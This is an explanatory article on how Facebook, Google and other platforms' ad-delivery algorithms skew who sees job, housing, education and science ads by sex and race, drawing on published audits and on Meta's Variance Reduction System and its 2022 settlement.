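Whenever Facebook has space to show a user an ad, its software holds an auction among the ads whose target audience includes that user. The highest bid doesn't always win. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that Facebook's parent company, Meta, uses to rank the ads:

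total value = advertiser bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. The quality score rates the ad's text and images. Advertisers usually set only a budget and let Meta bid for them, so Meta's machine learning controls the bid as well as these two terms.

Suppose a lumber yard and a supermarket both advertise jobs. Each bids $2 per click, and each ad has a quality score of 0.01. The software predicts that 2.1% of men and 1.9% of women would click on the lumber yard's ad, and that 1.9% of men and 2.1% of women would click on the supermarket's.

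| User | Lumber ad | Supermarket ad | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 2 × 0.021 + 0.01 = 0.052 | 2 × 0.019 + 0.01 = 0.048 | Lumber |
| Woman | 2 × 0.019 + 0.01 = 0.048 | 2 × 0.021 + 0.01 = 0.052 | Supermarket |

If no other ads competed, every man would see the lumber ad and every woman the supermarket ad, although neither employer asked for this and the predictions differ by only 0.2 percentage points. The employers would gain little, because among 10,000 men and 10,000 women the auction would produce 420 clicks, compared with about 400 if the ads were shown at random. Real auctions don't separate the sexes this completely, because predictions vary from person to person and many other ads compete.

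### Identical targeting, different audiences

Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through Optimization*, tested whether delivery alone could skew an ad's audience. They spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of Facebook ads and compared who saw them.

Facebook told advertisers the sex of an ad's viewers but not their race, so the researchers inferred race from location. They used North Carolina's public voter records, which include each person's race, and uploaded a list of white voters from one set of media regions, including Raleigh–Durham, and Black voters from another, including Charlotte. When Facebook reported that someone in Raleigh had seen the ad, the researchers could infer that the person was white. They also made a list with the regions reversed, to check that they weren't mistaking a regional difference for a racial one. About 10% of the ads' viewers were outside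 both sets of regions, so the researchers could not infer their race.

The researchers first ran the same ad with daily budgets from $1 to $50. The audience was more than 55% male at very low budgets and less than 45% male at high ones, probably because competition from other advertisers makes women more expensive to reach. In later experiments, they gave the ads they compared the same budget.

The ad's content had a much larger effect. An ad for bodybuilding reached an audience that was more than 75% male, while one for cosmetics reached an audience that was more than 90% female. When the researchers removed the text, headline and image and left only the link, the audience was 48% male for the bodybuilding ad and 40% male for the cosmetics ad. Restoring the text and headline changed little, but restoring the image brought back the large gap.

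### Pictures that only a computer could see

These gaps were there from the start, before users had had time to react, so they did not begin with men clicking more often on the bodybuilding ad and Facebook responding by showing it to more men. When Ali and colleagues swapped the two ads' images after six and a half hours, the proportions of men and women reversed within an hour, with no significant change in how often either sex clicked.

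For a stricter test, the researchers chose five pictures likely to appeal to men and five likely to appeal to women, and made them 98% transparent. To a person, each looked like a blank white square, but the file still contained the picture. Among all US users, the audience for ads with hidden masculine pictures was 58% male, compared with 44% for ads with hidden feminine ones. The visible versions reached about the same audiences.

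Users could not have reacted differently to squares that looked identical, so Facebook's software must have analyzed the image files and used the results to choose an audience. It may well have learned from earlier users' clicks which pictures tend to interest men, so users' behavior probably still played a part. But Facebook chose to make such predictions and act on them before anyone had responded to the new ad.

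### Job and housing ads

Ali and colleagues then advertised eleven types of job, with links to real listings. They ran five versions of each ad, showing a white man, a white woman, a Black man, a Black woman or no person. All the ads had the same target audience and budget and ran for the same 24 hours. The researchers also advertised homes in North Carolina.

| Ad | Audience reached |
|---|---|
| Lumber industry jobs | 90% male, 72% white |
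| Supermarket cashier jobs | 85% female |
| Janitor jobs | Over 65% female, over 75% Black |
| Taxi jobs | 75% Black |
| Luxury homes to rent | About 73% Black |
| Cheap houses to buy | About 51% Black |

Competition from other advertisers alone can't explain these differences, because the lumber and taxi ads competed for the same users at the same time with the same budget. Another employer's lumber ads, with different wording and pictures, might not reach mostly white men as these did.

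Compared with a control ad that linked to Google, the ads for cheap houses went disproportionately to white users, and the ads for luxury rentals showed little skew. The target list was half Black and half white, and the audience for the cheap houses was split almost evenly too. But the audiences for the control ad and the luxury rentals were both more than half Black, in about the same proportion. Perhaps more of the Black voters on the list had Facebook accounts, or more were online that day.

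### Why auditors run ads in pairs

An auditor can't judge ad delivery from one ad, because who sees it also depends on who is online and what other advertisers bid. Auditors usually run two ads at the same time and target the same audience with both, as Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2025) describe in *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*. If more men are online that day, or other advertisers are bidding heavily for women, both ads are affected equally. Auditors can then attribute any remaining difference in who sees them to the platform's delivery software.

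The auditor then checks whether chance could explain the difference. Let s₁ and s₂ be the shares of women who saw each ad, n₁ and n₂ the numbers of people who saw them, and p the share of women in the two audiences combined:

Z = (s₁ − s₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Auditors usually count a gap as statistically significant if Z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. If 1,000 people saw each ad, and one audience was 60% female and the other 50%, Z is about 4.5. With only 100 people per ad, the same gap gives a Z of about 1.4 and could easily be due to chance.

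### Jobs with equal qualifications

American employment law lets advertisers prefer people with the qualifications a job really requires. Facebook could have argued that its ads for lumber jobs went mostly to men because more men were qualified. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) largely ruled out this explanation by pairing jobs that required similar qualifications but were at companies or in industries with different proportions of women.

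| Job | Mostly male workforce | Workforce with more women |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (98% of drivers are men) | Instacart (over 50% of drivers are women) |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (19% of all employees are women) | Netflix (35% of technical staff are women) |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive (17.9% of sales staff at car dealers are women) | Reeds Jewelers (62% of sales staff in jewelry stores are women) |

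The researchers ran each pair of ads three times on Facebook and three times on LinkedIn, with neutral pictures such as company logos. In all nine Facebook comparisons, the ad for the company with more women reached an audience with a significantly higher proportion of women. On LinkedIn, eight of the nine comparisons showed no significant difference and the ninth was barely significant. In nine independent tests of a neutral platform, the chance of at least one significant result is 37%.

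LinkedIn may still have a smaller skew that the study couldn't detect. LinkedIn doesn't report viewers' sex, so the researchers inferred it from location, which LinkedIn withheld for roughly a third or more of the people who saw the ads. In one run, among the viewers whose sex they could infer, 49% of those who saw the Domino's ad and 54% of those who saw the Instacart ad were female. That gap is in the expected direction, but with about 900 people in total, it needed to exceed 6.5 percentage points to be statistically significant.

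Some of the pairs are also more convincing than others. In MIT Technology Review's *Facebook’s ad algorithms are still excluding women from seeing jobs* (2021), Piotr Sapiezynski, who worked on the 2019 experiments but not on this study, said that selling cars and selling jewelry might require different skills, but that the difference between delivering pizza and delivering groceries was negligible. The driver ads are therefore the best evidence of a skew that an employer could not lawfully justify by qualifications. It is less clear whether the law that binds employers also applies to the platforms that carry their ads.

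Employers might share some of the responsibility, because the ad settings they choose can affect the skew. Imana and colleagues first asked both platforms to find people likely to apply, which encourages the platforms to predict who will respond. They then repeated the Facebook ads with the "reach" setting, which is supposed to show an ad to as many people as possible. The gaps shrank, but the skew was still significant in at least two of the three comparisons for each type of job.

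### College ads and race

*Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) used the same method to study race. Black students make up 25% of students at American for-profit colleges and 14% at public ones. The researchers paired three for-profit colleges with public colleges that also offered online degrees and admitted about half or more of their applicants. One pair was Strayer University, where 79% of students are Black, and Colorado State University, where 7% are.

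Each ad showed a campus or logo, with no people. Facebook showed the for-profit college's ad to a higher proportion of Black users in all six comparisons, and the gap was significant in five. The researchers then used pictures from the colleges' own advertising, with a Black student for each for-profit college and a white student for each public one. The gap between Strayer and Colorado State grew from 7 to 11 percentage points in the comparison the researchers highlight.

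They also tested ads for three private universities that had faced legal scrutiny over their marketing or recruitment. DeVry University's ad reached an audience that was 52% Black, compared with 44% for Colorado State's. The gap was significant for two of the three universities.

Seeing an ad for a for-profit college can harm a user. Students at these colleges default on their loans more often and earn less than comparable students elsewhere, according to research that Imana and colleagues cite. A Black user may see more ads for these colleges and fewer for public ones, even if both advertise to everyone equally. A 2022 settlement with the US government requires Meta to even out the audiences of housing ads. Meta has voluntarily done the same for job and credit ads, but not for education ads.

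The colleges differ in reputation as well as ownership, and some users may already have known about one of them. The researchers reduced this problem by avoiding elite colleges and advertising to people in North Carolina, where none of the colleges is based, but they could not remove it completely.

The claim that bias reflects society fits both studies better than it fits most of the pricing cases. The audiences matched existing differences among workers and students, which probably entered Facebook's software through data on past behavior. Changing one setting also reduced the skew in who saw job ads. But nobody outside the company can check what the software learned or retrain it on other data.

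### Audits from 2025 and 2026

Auditors often have to guess users' race from names and addresses, because few states publish it in their voter records. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann's 2025 study shows that mistakes in these guesses can hide a real skew in ad delivery. Suppose an auditor targets equal numbers of people labeled Black and white, but 20% of the labels in each group are wrong. If the true share of Black viewers differs by 10 percentage points between two ads, the auditor will measure a gap of only about 6. With 300 people seeing each ad, a gap of 10 points would be statistically significant and one of 6 would not.

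Imana and colleagues propose correcting for the expected error in guessing people's race. In simulations, their method detected skews that an ordinary audit missed. An audit that relies on guessed race and finds no skew is therefore weak evidence of fair delivery unless it corrects for that error.

Ads for public services can have a similar problem. For *Into the Unknown*, Corpus and Koenecke (2026) worked with a state agency that used Google Search ads to promote advice and grants for small businesses. The agency wanted men and women to see the ads equally, partly because women own only 39% of American businesses. From April to November 2024, Google showed the ads disproportionately to users it had classified as male. The agency then split its budget among separate campaigns, which reduced the skew.

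This was a real campaign, not a paired experiment, so it can't show how much of the skew came from Google's predictions. Search ads appear when someone types particular words, and more men may have searched for help starting a business. Google also couldn't classify every user by sex. Corpus and Koenecke warn that users labeled "unknown" may be more likely to be poor or non-binary, so an agency that targets only users classified as men or women could exclude people it wants to help.

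### Does showing people relevant ads serve them?

After the 2021 study, a Facebook spokesperson told The Intercept (2021) that the company tries to show people the ads "they will be most interested in". This is a reasonable aim for most advertising. When Ali and colleagues advertised lists of the year's best albums, the audience was 80% white for the country music ad and 13% white for the hip-hop ad. Few people would have been better off if Facebook had made the racial mix of the two audiences match.

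Showing ads to the people most likely to be interested can help job seekers and employers too. Suppose an employer can afford to show a job ad to 1,000 people from a pool of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and 90 of the men and 30 of the women would want the job. Random delivery would reach about 60 interested people. If the software knew only each user's sex, it would show the ad to all the men and reach 90 interested people. The employer would get 50% more interested people for the same money, but the 30 women who wanted the job would never see the ad.

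If the software could predict each person's interest perfectly, it would reach all 120 interested people, including every interested woman, but the audience would still be skewed because only a quarter of it would be women. The main reply to Facebook is that its predictions come partly from the past behavior of other members of a group. Imana and colleagues write in the college study that a Black user may get a higher relevance score for a for-profit college because other Black people interacted with it, or because similar colleges targeted other Black people. In the second case, the user's supposed interest would partly reflect earlier advertisers' choices.

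This reply is plausible, but the Facebook audits can't prove it. Facebook also has data on what each user has read and clicked on. If more men than women had individually shown an interest in driving for Domino's, accurate personal predictions would also produce a skew. The auditors see only totals for each ad, so they can't tell whether the software passed over women who wanted the job.

The best evidence on this question comes from job boards. Zhang and Kuhn (2025), in *Measuring Bias in Job Recommender Systems*, created profiles that were identical except for sex on China's four largest job boards and compared the jobs the sites recommended. Jobs recommended to the female profiles paid 0.2% less, required 0.9% less experience and more often mentioned qualities such as patience and beauty. The gaps arose mainly because the sites matched the wording of job ads to the sex stated in new users'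 profiles. Users' activity on the site and recruiters' responses to them contributed relatively little. These sites therefore based their recommendations partly on sex, although the effects were small and Facebook's software may work differently.

A person can't easily correct a wrong prediction. Ali and colleagues point out that a woman who wants to see ads aimed at men can buy a men's magazine, but on Facebook she won't know which ads she is missing. The advertiser may not know that she is missing them either. Aleksandra Korolova, who worked on both the 2019 and 2021 studies, told The Intercept that Facebook may be "overruling advertiser desires for broad and diverse outreach" to serve its own business interests.

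The case against using predicted clicks to deliver job and housing ads seems stronger than the case for it. Missing a job ad can mean missing out on a job, which matters much more than missing an ad for a country album. Sapiezynski told MIT Technology Review that Facebook could turn off its predictions for housing, job and loan ads without affecting the rest of its service. Employers would probably then pay more for each applicant. Turning off the predictions would not necessarily balance the audiences, though, because an ad with a small budget might still reach fewer women than men.

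## Ad disparities caused by prices and by thin data

An ad can reach mostly men even if the platform's software makes no assumptions about what women like, because other advertisers may be paying more to reach women. *Bidding Strategies with Gender Nondiscrimination Constraints for Online Ad Auctions* (Nasr and Tschantz, 2019) reports that Google raised this possibility after researchers found that Google showed ads for a career-coaching service more often to simulated men than to simulated women. Those researchers could not check this explanation because they could not see other advertisers' bids.

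### A science-careers ad in 191 countries

*Algorithmic Bias?* (Lambrecht and Tucker, 2019) is the best-known test of this explanation. The researchers worked with a small website about careers in science, technology, engineering and math (STEM), which ran the same Facebook ad in 191 countries. The ad offered "Information about STEM careers" to men and women over 18. The website bid up to 20 cents per click, and later up to 60 cents in 29 countries where the ad was reaching too few people.

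| Age | Times men saw the ad | Times women saw the ad | Women's views per 100 men's views |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 746,719 | 649,590 | 87 |
| 25–34 | 662,996 | 495,996 | 75 |
| 35–44 | 412,457 | 283,596 | 69 |
| 45–54 | 307,701 | 224,809 | 73 |
| 55–64 | 209,608 | 176,454 | 84 |
| 65 and over | 192,317 | 153,470 | 80 |
| All ages | 2,531,798 | 1,983,915 | 78 |

Women clicked on 0.167% of the ads they saw, compared with 0.131% for men, so software that predicted clicks accurately should have favored women.

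Local sexism did not seem to explain the gap either. Lambrecht and Tucker compared countries using World Bank figures on women's employment, girls' schooling and equality between the sexes. None of these measures was significantly related to the gap in the number of people reached, but this test is fairly weak because the World Bank had an equality score for only 42 of the countries. When the researchers counted views instead of people, two measures were related to the gap, which was wider where more women worked and narrower where more girls went to secondary school.

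The researchers also considered whether Facebook had fewer women to show the ad to. They cite figures of 44% for women's share of Facebook profiles worldwide and 59% for their share of active users. Women also accounted for 44% of the ad's views, so there was no overall skew relative to profiles. Active users are probably the better baseline, since people see ads only when they use the site, but the size of the gap then depends heavily on the 59% figure.

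### What women's attention costs

At the time, Facebook gave advertisers a suggested bid for each group of users. Lambrecht and Tucker collected these bids, which averaged 45 cents and were about 5 cents higher for women than for men. The difference was about 12 cents at ages 25 to 34 and 10 cents at ages 35 to 44, where the ad also reached relatively few women. The match between price and reach is imperfect, because women aged 45 to 54 also saw the ad much less than men, though the suggested bid for them was only about 3 cents higher.

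The website paid the same per click for both sexes, about 12.1 cents. This doesn't contradict the price explanation, because the website made the same maximum bid for everyone and paid only when it won. It could have lost most of the expensive auctions for women and won the cheap ones.

Suppose an employer has $100 to spend on a job ad, and each view by a man costs 4 cents while each view by a woman costs 6 cents.

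| How the employer spends the $100 | Men's views | Women's views | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the cheapest views | 2,500 | 0 | 0% |
| $50 on each sex | 1,250 | 833 | 40% |
| $40 on men and $60 on women | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |

Software designed to get the most views for the money will choose the first option. Real prices vary from view to view, so the software would still buy some views by women when they are cheap. Splitting the money equally between men and women doesn't produce an equal audience, and reaching equal numbers of each gives the employer 500 fewer views.

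Competition can skew an audience even if every view costs the same. In an example from *Toward Controlling Discrimination in Online Ad Auctions* (2019), two advertisers have $30 each and bid $1 per view. One wants only women, and the other wants everybody. After 20 men and 20 women visit the site, the advertiser that wants everybody has won all 20 men and, because the auction breaks ties at random, about 10 of the women. It has spent its $30 on an audience that is about two-thirds male.

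### How strong is the price explanation?

Women's clicks don't show what Facebook had predicted. Its software may have wrongly predicted that women would ignore a science ad. The software does make such predictions, since Ali and colleagues found that it chose audiences based on an ad's picture before anyone had responded. If it had learned this stereotype about women from users worldwide and applied it everywhere, comparing countries would not reveal it. Lambrecht and Tucker could not see the predictions or rival advertisers' bids, and they call their evidence on bidding "suggestive rather than conclusive".

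Ali and colleagues' budget experiment is stronger evidence that prices matter. They changed only the daily budget, and the audience went from mostly male to mostly female as the budget rose. *Bidding Strategies for Proportional Representation in Advertisement Campaigns* (2023) simulated ads for entertainment jobs, where men and women each make up half the workforce, and found that equal bids bought a mostly male audience when women cost more to reach, especially on a small budget. Neither result shows how much of the gap in the STEM ad came from prices.

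Lambrecht and Tucker repeated the test in the United States on three other platforms:

| Platform | Men's views | Women's views | Men's click rate | Women's click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's display ads | 38,000 | 26,817 | 0.97% | 1.71% |
| Instagram | 9,595 | 1,560 | 0.59% | 0.27% |
| Twitter | 66,243 | 52,363 | Not available | Not available |

Men saw the ad more often on all three platforms, but the reasons may differ. On Instagram, men also clicked more, although the women's rate is based on about four clicks. On Twitter, the campaign spent $46.84 on men and $31.00 on women, or 71 cents per thousand views for men and 59 cents for women. As on Facebook, little can be inferred about the auctions the campaign lost from the prices of those it won, but the Twitter figures don't support the price explanation.

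### Names and arrest ads

Causes other than prices can also look like prejudice. Latanya Sweeney, a Harvard professor, found that a Google search for her name brought up the ad "Latanya Sweeney, Arrested?". The ad came from Instant Checkmate, a company that sells public records, but the company had no arrest record for her. For *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (Sweeney, 2013), she searched for 2,184 full names of real people on Google and on the Reuters news site, which carried ads supplied by Google. Each person had a first name given mostly to Black babies or mostly to white babies.

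On Reuters, 60% of the Instant Checkmate ads for Black-associated names used the word "arrest", compared with 48% for white-associated names. The rate was 86% for DeShawn and 23% for Jill, with exceptions such as Dustin, a mostly white name, at 81%, and Imani, a mostly Black name, at 25%. On Google's own site, Instant Checkmate ads appeared 366 times for Black-associated names and 66 times for white-associated names.

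The ads did not depend on whether a person had been arrested. Instant Checkmate's database listed an arrest record for someone called Kristen Sparrow, but searching for that name brought up none of the company's ads.

Instant Checkmate told Sweeney that it gave Google the same ad wording for groups of last names and did not choose wording by first name. If so, clicks by the public may have caused the difference in wording. Google tries several versions of an ad and learns to show the one that attracts the most clicks, so it would show more arrest ads for Black names if people clicked on those ads more often. Privacy International's *Embedded racism determines online advertising placement* reports that Google and Instant Checkmate both denied racial profiling. Sweeney had no access to the companies' data and could not say who was responsible.

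### Learning slowly about rare names

A later study, *Apparent algorithmic discrimination and real-time algorithmic learning in digital search advertising* (Lambrecht and Tucker, 2024), suggested a cause that doesn't require anyone to be prejudiced. When an ad is new, Google has to show it to some people to find out whether they will click. In the paper's example, Google needs 100 views to recognize a bad ad. If 3,000 people search for one name and 300 for another, Google will show the bad ad to 100 people in each group before dropping it. That is 3% of the people searching for the common name and 33% of those searching for the rare one.

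They tested the idea in 2019 with a harmless ad for government jobs. They combined 62 of the first names Sweeney had used with 14 common last names, left out three celebrities, and ran a separate Google campaign for each of the remaining 865 names. After six weeks, Google still considered twice as many of the ads for Black names eligible to appear:

| | Black names | White names |
|---|---|---|
| Ads still eligible | 22% | 11% |
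| Average click rate | 0.53% | 0.56% |
| Ads with a quality score | 74% | 95% |
| Average monthly searches per name | 4,618 | 13,011 |
| Average views per ad | 13 | 88 |

Click rates were almost the same, so users' reactions can't explain the gap. All the ads Google scored got low scores, but it had scored fewer of the ads for Black names because fewer people had searched for those names. Once the researchers controlled for search volume, the gap in eligibility fell from 11 percentage points to less than 5 and was no longer statistically significant. Prices seem to have contributed too, since controlling for the estimated bid needed to appear on the first page cut the gap to about 7 points.

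But people don't necessarily see an ad that is eligible to appear. White names had 2.8 times as many searches as Black names but 6.8 times as many ad views. By these averages, a search for a white name was more than twice as likely to bring up the ad during the six weeks, the opposite of the example with 300 and 3,000 people. This comparison is uncertain because Google gives only rough figures for searches. The experiment shows that Google took longer to judge ads for rare names, but it doesn't show that people searching for those names saw the bad ad more often.

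Slow learning also fits only part of what Sweeney found. It could help explain why more Instant Checkmate ads appeared for Black names on Google, but it could explain the difference in wording only if Google tended to settle on the neutral version after enough clicks. It also doesn't rule out deliberate choices by advertisers. In the 2019 data, an average of 2.5 public-records companies were advertising alongside the test ad for Black names and 2.0 for white names, and Lambrecht and Tucker had no information about those companies' policies.

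Faster learning can do harm if the ad is useful. In a smaller test, Lambrecht and Tucker advertised a government website about employment discrimination to people who searched for "discrimination" and a religion. Within a day, Google had given low scores to the ads for Jewish and Muslim searches, after 18 and 20 views, and made them ineligible. Most of the ads for other religions had two views or fewer and stayed eligible. The people who searched for help most often therefore lost the ad first. A one-day test with so few views is only an illustration.

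### What would fix these problems

Cleaner training data would not fix disparities caused by prices or by thin data. If women cost more to reach, a small advertiser would still lose auctions to show them ads, even if the platform predicted every user's interest perfectly. Publishing the software's code would not help much either. Lambrecht and Tucker point out that it would show only a program designed to keep advertisers' costs down.

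An advertiser could instead try to correct the disparity by running separate campaigns for men and women. Lambrecht and Tucker tried this with the STEM ad, but Facebook refused because its rules against discrimination did not allow a job ad to exclude either sex.

Nasr and Tschantz propose that advertisers adjust their bids during a campaign. Suppose an advertiser values every view at 20 cents, while rivals bid 21 cents for women and 5 cents for men. The advertiser won't let either sex get more than one view ahead of the other. A woman visits the site, followed by two men.

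- If the advertiser always bids 20 cents, it loses the woman, wins the first man for 5 cents and has to skip the second. It gains 15 cents.
- If it bids 22 cents for the woman, it wins and pays the second-highest bid, 21 cents, for a loss of 1 cent. It can then win both men and gains 29 cents overall.

Without the limit, the advertiser would win both men and gain 30 cents, so a balanced audience costs it only 1 cent in this example. In Nasr and Tschantz's simulations, the cost varied but was manageable in the more realistic settings, and the simulated Google earned about the same or more. An advertiser could balance its audience this way without the platform's cooperation, as long as the platform let it bid differently for men and women.

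To address slow learning, Lambrecht and Tucker suggest that platforms pool data from similar campaigns. Their 865 identical ads had about 44,000 views altogether, but Google judged each one mostly on its own record. Judging ads for rare names after fewer views would cause more mistakes, because an ad that 1% of people click on has a 37% chance of getting no clicks in its first 100 views. But if people searching for rare names want different things from most users, pooling will let the majority's clicks decide what they see.

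### Are prices and rare names social causes?

The higher price of showing ads to women probably has social causes. Lambrecht and Tucker cite an estimate that women control $4.3 trillion of the $5.9 trillion that American consumers spend. They also studied a retailer's ads for household goods and found that, among people who clicked, women were more likely than men to put something in their shopping cart. If women do more of the household shopping, retailers will pay more to reach them and may outbid employers advertising jobs.

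Retailers bid more to reach women because women are valuable customers, which is not a disadvantage in itself. Sellers can also bid more for any other group they want to reach. *Multi-Category Fairness in Sponsored Search Auctions* (2019) raises the possibility that parents will miss job ads because other advertisers are competing for their attention.

If prices caused the gap in the STEM ad, the gap only loosely fits the claim that bias reflects society. Women are underrepresented in science, but the ad could have reached fewer of them even if the training data didn't contain that inequality. Facebook chose to make job ads compete with ads for household goods, and a separate auction for job ads would probably have narrowed the gap. But counting this choice as developers passing on inequality stretches the claim to cover ordinary selling to the highest bidder.

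Black-associated names are rare partly because Black Americans are a minority and are less likely than white Americans to have common first names. Sweeney cites research by the economists Roland Fryer and Steven Levitt, who found that distinctively Black names emerged in the 1970s and linked them to the Black Power movement.

Yet the learning process would work the same way for any rare search. In Lambrecht and Tucker's example, an ad for an untrustworthy currency exchange would last longer for people converting Namibian dollars to Mongolian tugriks than for those converting US dollars to euros, a delay that has nothing to do with race. The harm can still depend on race, because an ad hinting at an arrest is likely to do more damage to someone whom employers are already less inclined to call back.

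## Meta's system for evening out ad delivery

Facebook first tried to make its housing, job and credit ads fairer by giving its software less information about users. In March 2018 the National Fair Housing Alliance, an American civil rights organization, and several other groups sued the company for letting landlords hide housing ads from members of protected groups. Under the settlement a year later, Facebook removed the targeting options for age, sex and ZIP code and changed Lookalike Audiences, a tool that finds users who resemble the people on an advertiser's list, such as its customers.

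### The failed first remedy

For housing, job and credit ads, Facebook replaced Lookalike Audiences with Special Ad Audiences, which worked the same way but ignored users' age, sex, ZIP code, school, relationship status, and religious and political views. To test whether this made a difference, Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, gave both tools the same lists of 10,000 New York voters. They showed the resulting audiences an ad for Google's search engine.

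| People on the list | Audience from Lookalike Audiences | Audience from Special Ad Audiences |
|---|---|---|
| All women | 96.1% women | 91.2% women |
| All men | Over 99% men | Over 95% men |

The results for age were similar. For race, the researchers gave the new tool a list of 10,000 Black voters from North Carolina. The audience it produced included about 62% of the Black voters on a second, larger list but only 12% of the white voters on a list of the same size as the second. Most people in that audience did not appear in the voter records, so its overall racial mix is unknown.

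The researchers also acted as an employer looking for people like its current staff, using a list of Facebook's own employees. The job ad's audience was 88% male, compared with 54% when they started from random phone numbers. An employer could easily have done this in good faith, believing that a tool with no data on sex could not favor men.

Sapiezynski and colleagues did not accuse Facebook of breaking the settlement. Even without using sex as an input, the tool could find men through proxies in users' online behavior. The change also did not alter ad delivery. When the researchers advertised to a roughly balanced Special Ad audience, an ad for jobs in artificial intelligence went mostly to men (66%) and one for supermarket jobs mostly to women (72%).

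### The 2022 settlement

In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act and announced a settlement the same day. It alleged that Meta let advertisers choose audiences by protected characteristics, and that Meta's tool for finding similar users and its delivery software both relied partly on such characteristics. The department accused Meta of both disparate treatment and disparate impact. Because the parties settled, no court ruled on the allegations.

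Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the most the law allowed. It also agreed to stop using Special Ad Audiences for housing ads and to build a system to reduce disparities in delivery. If the department found the new system inadequate, the settlement would end and the lawsuit would go ahead. Peter Romer-Friedman, a lawyer who had brought several cases against the company, told ProPublica that earlier negotiations had failed to hold it accountable for algorithmic bias. He thought the new agreement showed that fixing the problem had always been feasible and was "a question of will".

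The result was the Variance Reduction System (VRS), which Meta launched for American housing ads in January 2023. The settlement covered only housing, but Meta extended the system to job and credit ads in the United States that October, according to *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023). Roy Austin, then Meta's vice president of civil rights, wrote that the company could not wait for experts to agree on what fairness in advertising means.

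### How the system measures an audience

The VRS compares the people who saw an ad with the people who could have seen it. Its baseline is the eligible ratio, which for women is:

eligible ratio = ad views by eligible women / ad views by all eligible users

The views in this formula are of any ads on Meta's platforms over the previous 30 days. The delivery ratio uses only views of the ad in question:

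delivery ratio = women's views of this ad / all views of this ad

The baseline therefore gives more weight to people who use Facebook a lot. Suppose an ad's eligible audience consists of 100 men who each saw 30 ads last month and 100 women who each saw 20. Women make up half the audience, but their eligible ratio is 2,000/5,000, or 40%. If women account for 40% of its views, the VRS will treat the ad's delivery as perfectly balanced.

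The system then calculates what Meta calls variance, which differs from the statistical measure of that name:

variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

If the eligible ratios are 0.5 for men and 0.5 for women, and the delivery ratios are 0.4 and 0.6, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, or 10%. To match the eligible ratios, 10% of the ad's views would have to move from women to men. For race, the system adds up the differences for four groups: Black, Hispanic, white and everyone else.

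Meta takes users' sex from their profiles but estimates their race from surname and ZIP code, using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white, and a Black person is six times as likely as a white person to live in a certain ZIP code. The odds that someone with that surname and ZIP code is Black are then (0.4 × 6) to 0.6, or 4 to 1, which is a probability of 80%. Meta's threshold is 50%, so it would count this person as Black. Mistakes in these estimates can make a real disparity look smaller than it is, as they can in an outside audit.

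### How the system changes who sees an ad

After enough people have seen an ad, the VRS measures its audience and starts adjusting the advertiser's bids. Suppose an apartment ad with a $2 bid competes to be shown to a woman. The software predicts a 1.9% chance that she will click, and the ad has a quality score of 0.01, so its total value is 2 × 0.019 + 0.01 = 0.048. It loses to a shoe ad worth 0.052. If too few women have seen the apartment ad, the VRS might multiply the bid by 1.2. The total value rises to 2 × 1.2 × 0.019 + 0.01 = 0.0556, and the apartment ad wins. The system can also lower bids for people in a group that has seen the ad too often.

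Meta trained the VRS in advance by trial and error to choose the adjustments that reduce variance. Meta explains in *A new system to help ensure ads are delivered fairly* (2023) that the VRS receives totals for the whole audience, with random noise added to protect privacy, and a numerical summary of the person about to see an ad, but never that person's sex or estimated race. The summary presumably contains enough clues to sex and race for the adjustments to work. If so, the VRS reduces a disparity by using the kind of proxy that made Special Ad Audiences fail.

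Meta describes the goal as reducing variance "no matter the cause of that variance". That gives the VRS an advantage over cleaning up training data. If women see fewer housing ads because retailers outbid landlords for their attention, the VRS can raise the landlords' bids, whereas better predictions alone would change little. But because the system works on variance from any cause, no one can tell from its success whether a disparity came from past inequality in the data or from prices.

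Meta also admits that the system has several limits. The system has few chances to correct itself when an ad gets few views, and each measurement is delayed. An adjustment that improves the balance between men and women may worsen the balance by race.

### The targets and the official reviewer

The settlement does not require every ad to be balanced. It sets the percentage of housing ads that must have low variance, known as coverage:

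| Variance | Ads with at least 300 views | Ads with at least 1,000 views |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% or less | 90.2% | 91.7% |
| Sex, 5% or less | 78.3% | 84.5% |
| Estimated race, 10% or less | 80.1% | 81.0% |
| Estimated race, 5% or less | 56.8% | 61.0% |

So almost one in five housing ads with at least 1,000 views could miss the 10% mark on race without breaking the agreement.

Guidehouse, a consulting firm that Meta pays and the Justice Department approved, checks the results. Austin reports that Guidehouse's first two reviews, both published in 2023, found that Meta had met the targets. These findings depend on data that Meta supplies, which weakens them as evidence. Every four months, Meta sends Guidehouse the number of views by group for each ad, and Guidehouse recalculates the variance and coverage. Guidehouse runs no ads of its own, so it would have trouble detecting an error in those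 numbers. According to Imana and colleagues, it also receives no information about what the system costs advertisers.

### Running the same ad with and without the system

In the first independent test of the VRS, published in 2025, Imana and colleagues made two copies of each ad and labeled only one as a housing ad, which activates the system. They didn't use real housing ads, because Meta requires advertisers to label those. The six ads were for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services.

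Each copy ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget and targeted North Carolina voters from lists with equal numbers of Black and white people and of men and women. The researchers tested each ad for race and for sex on three sets of voters, which gave 36 pairs.

| | Without the VRS | With the VRS |
|---|---|---|
| Variance by race (18 pairs) | Above 10% in all 18 | Below 10% in all 18, and below 5% in 15 |
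| Variance by sex (18 pairs) | Below 5% in 15 | Lower still in some pairs |

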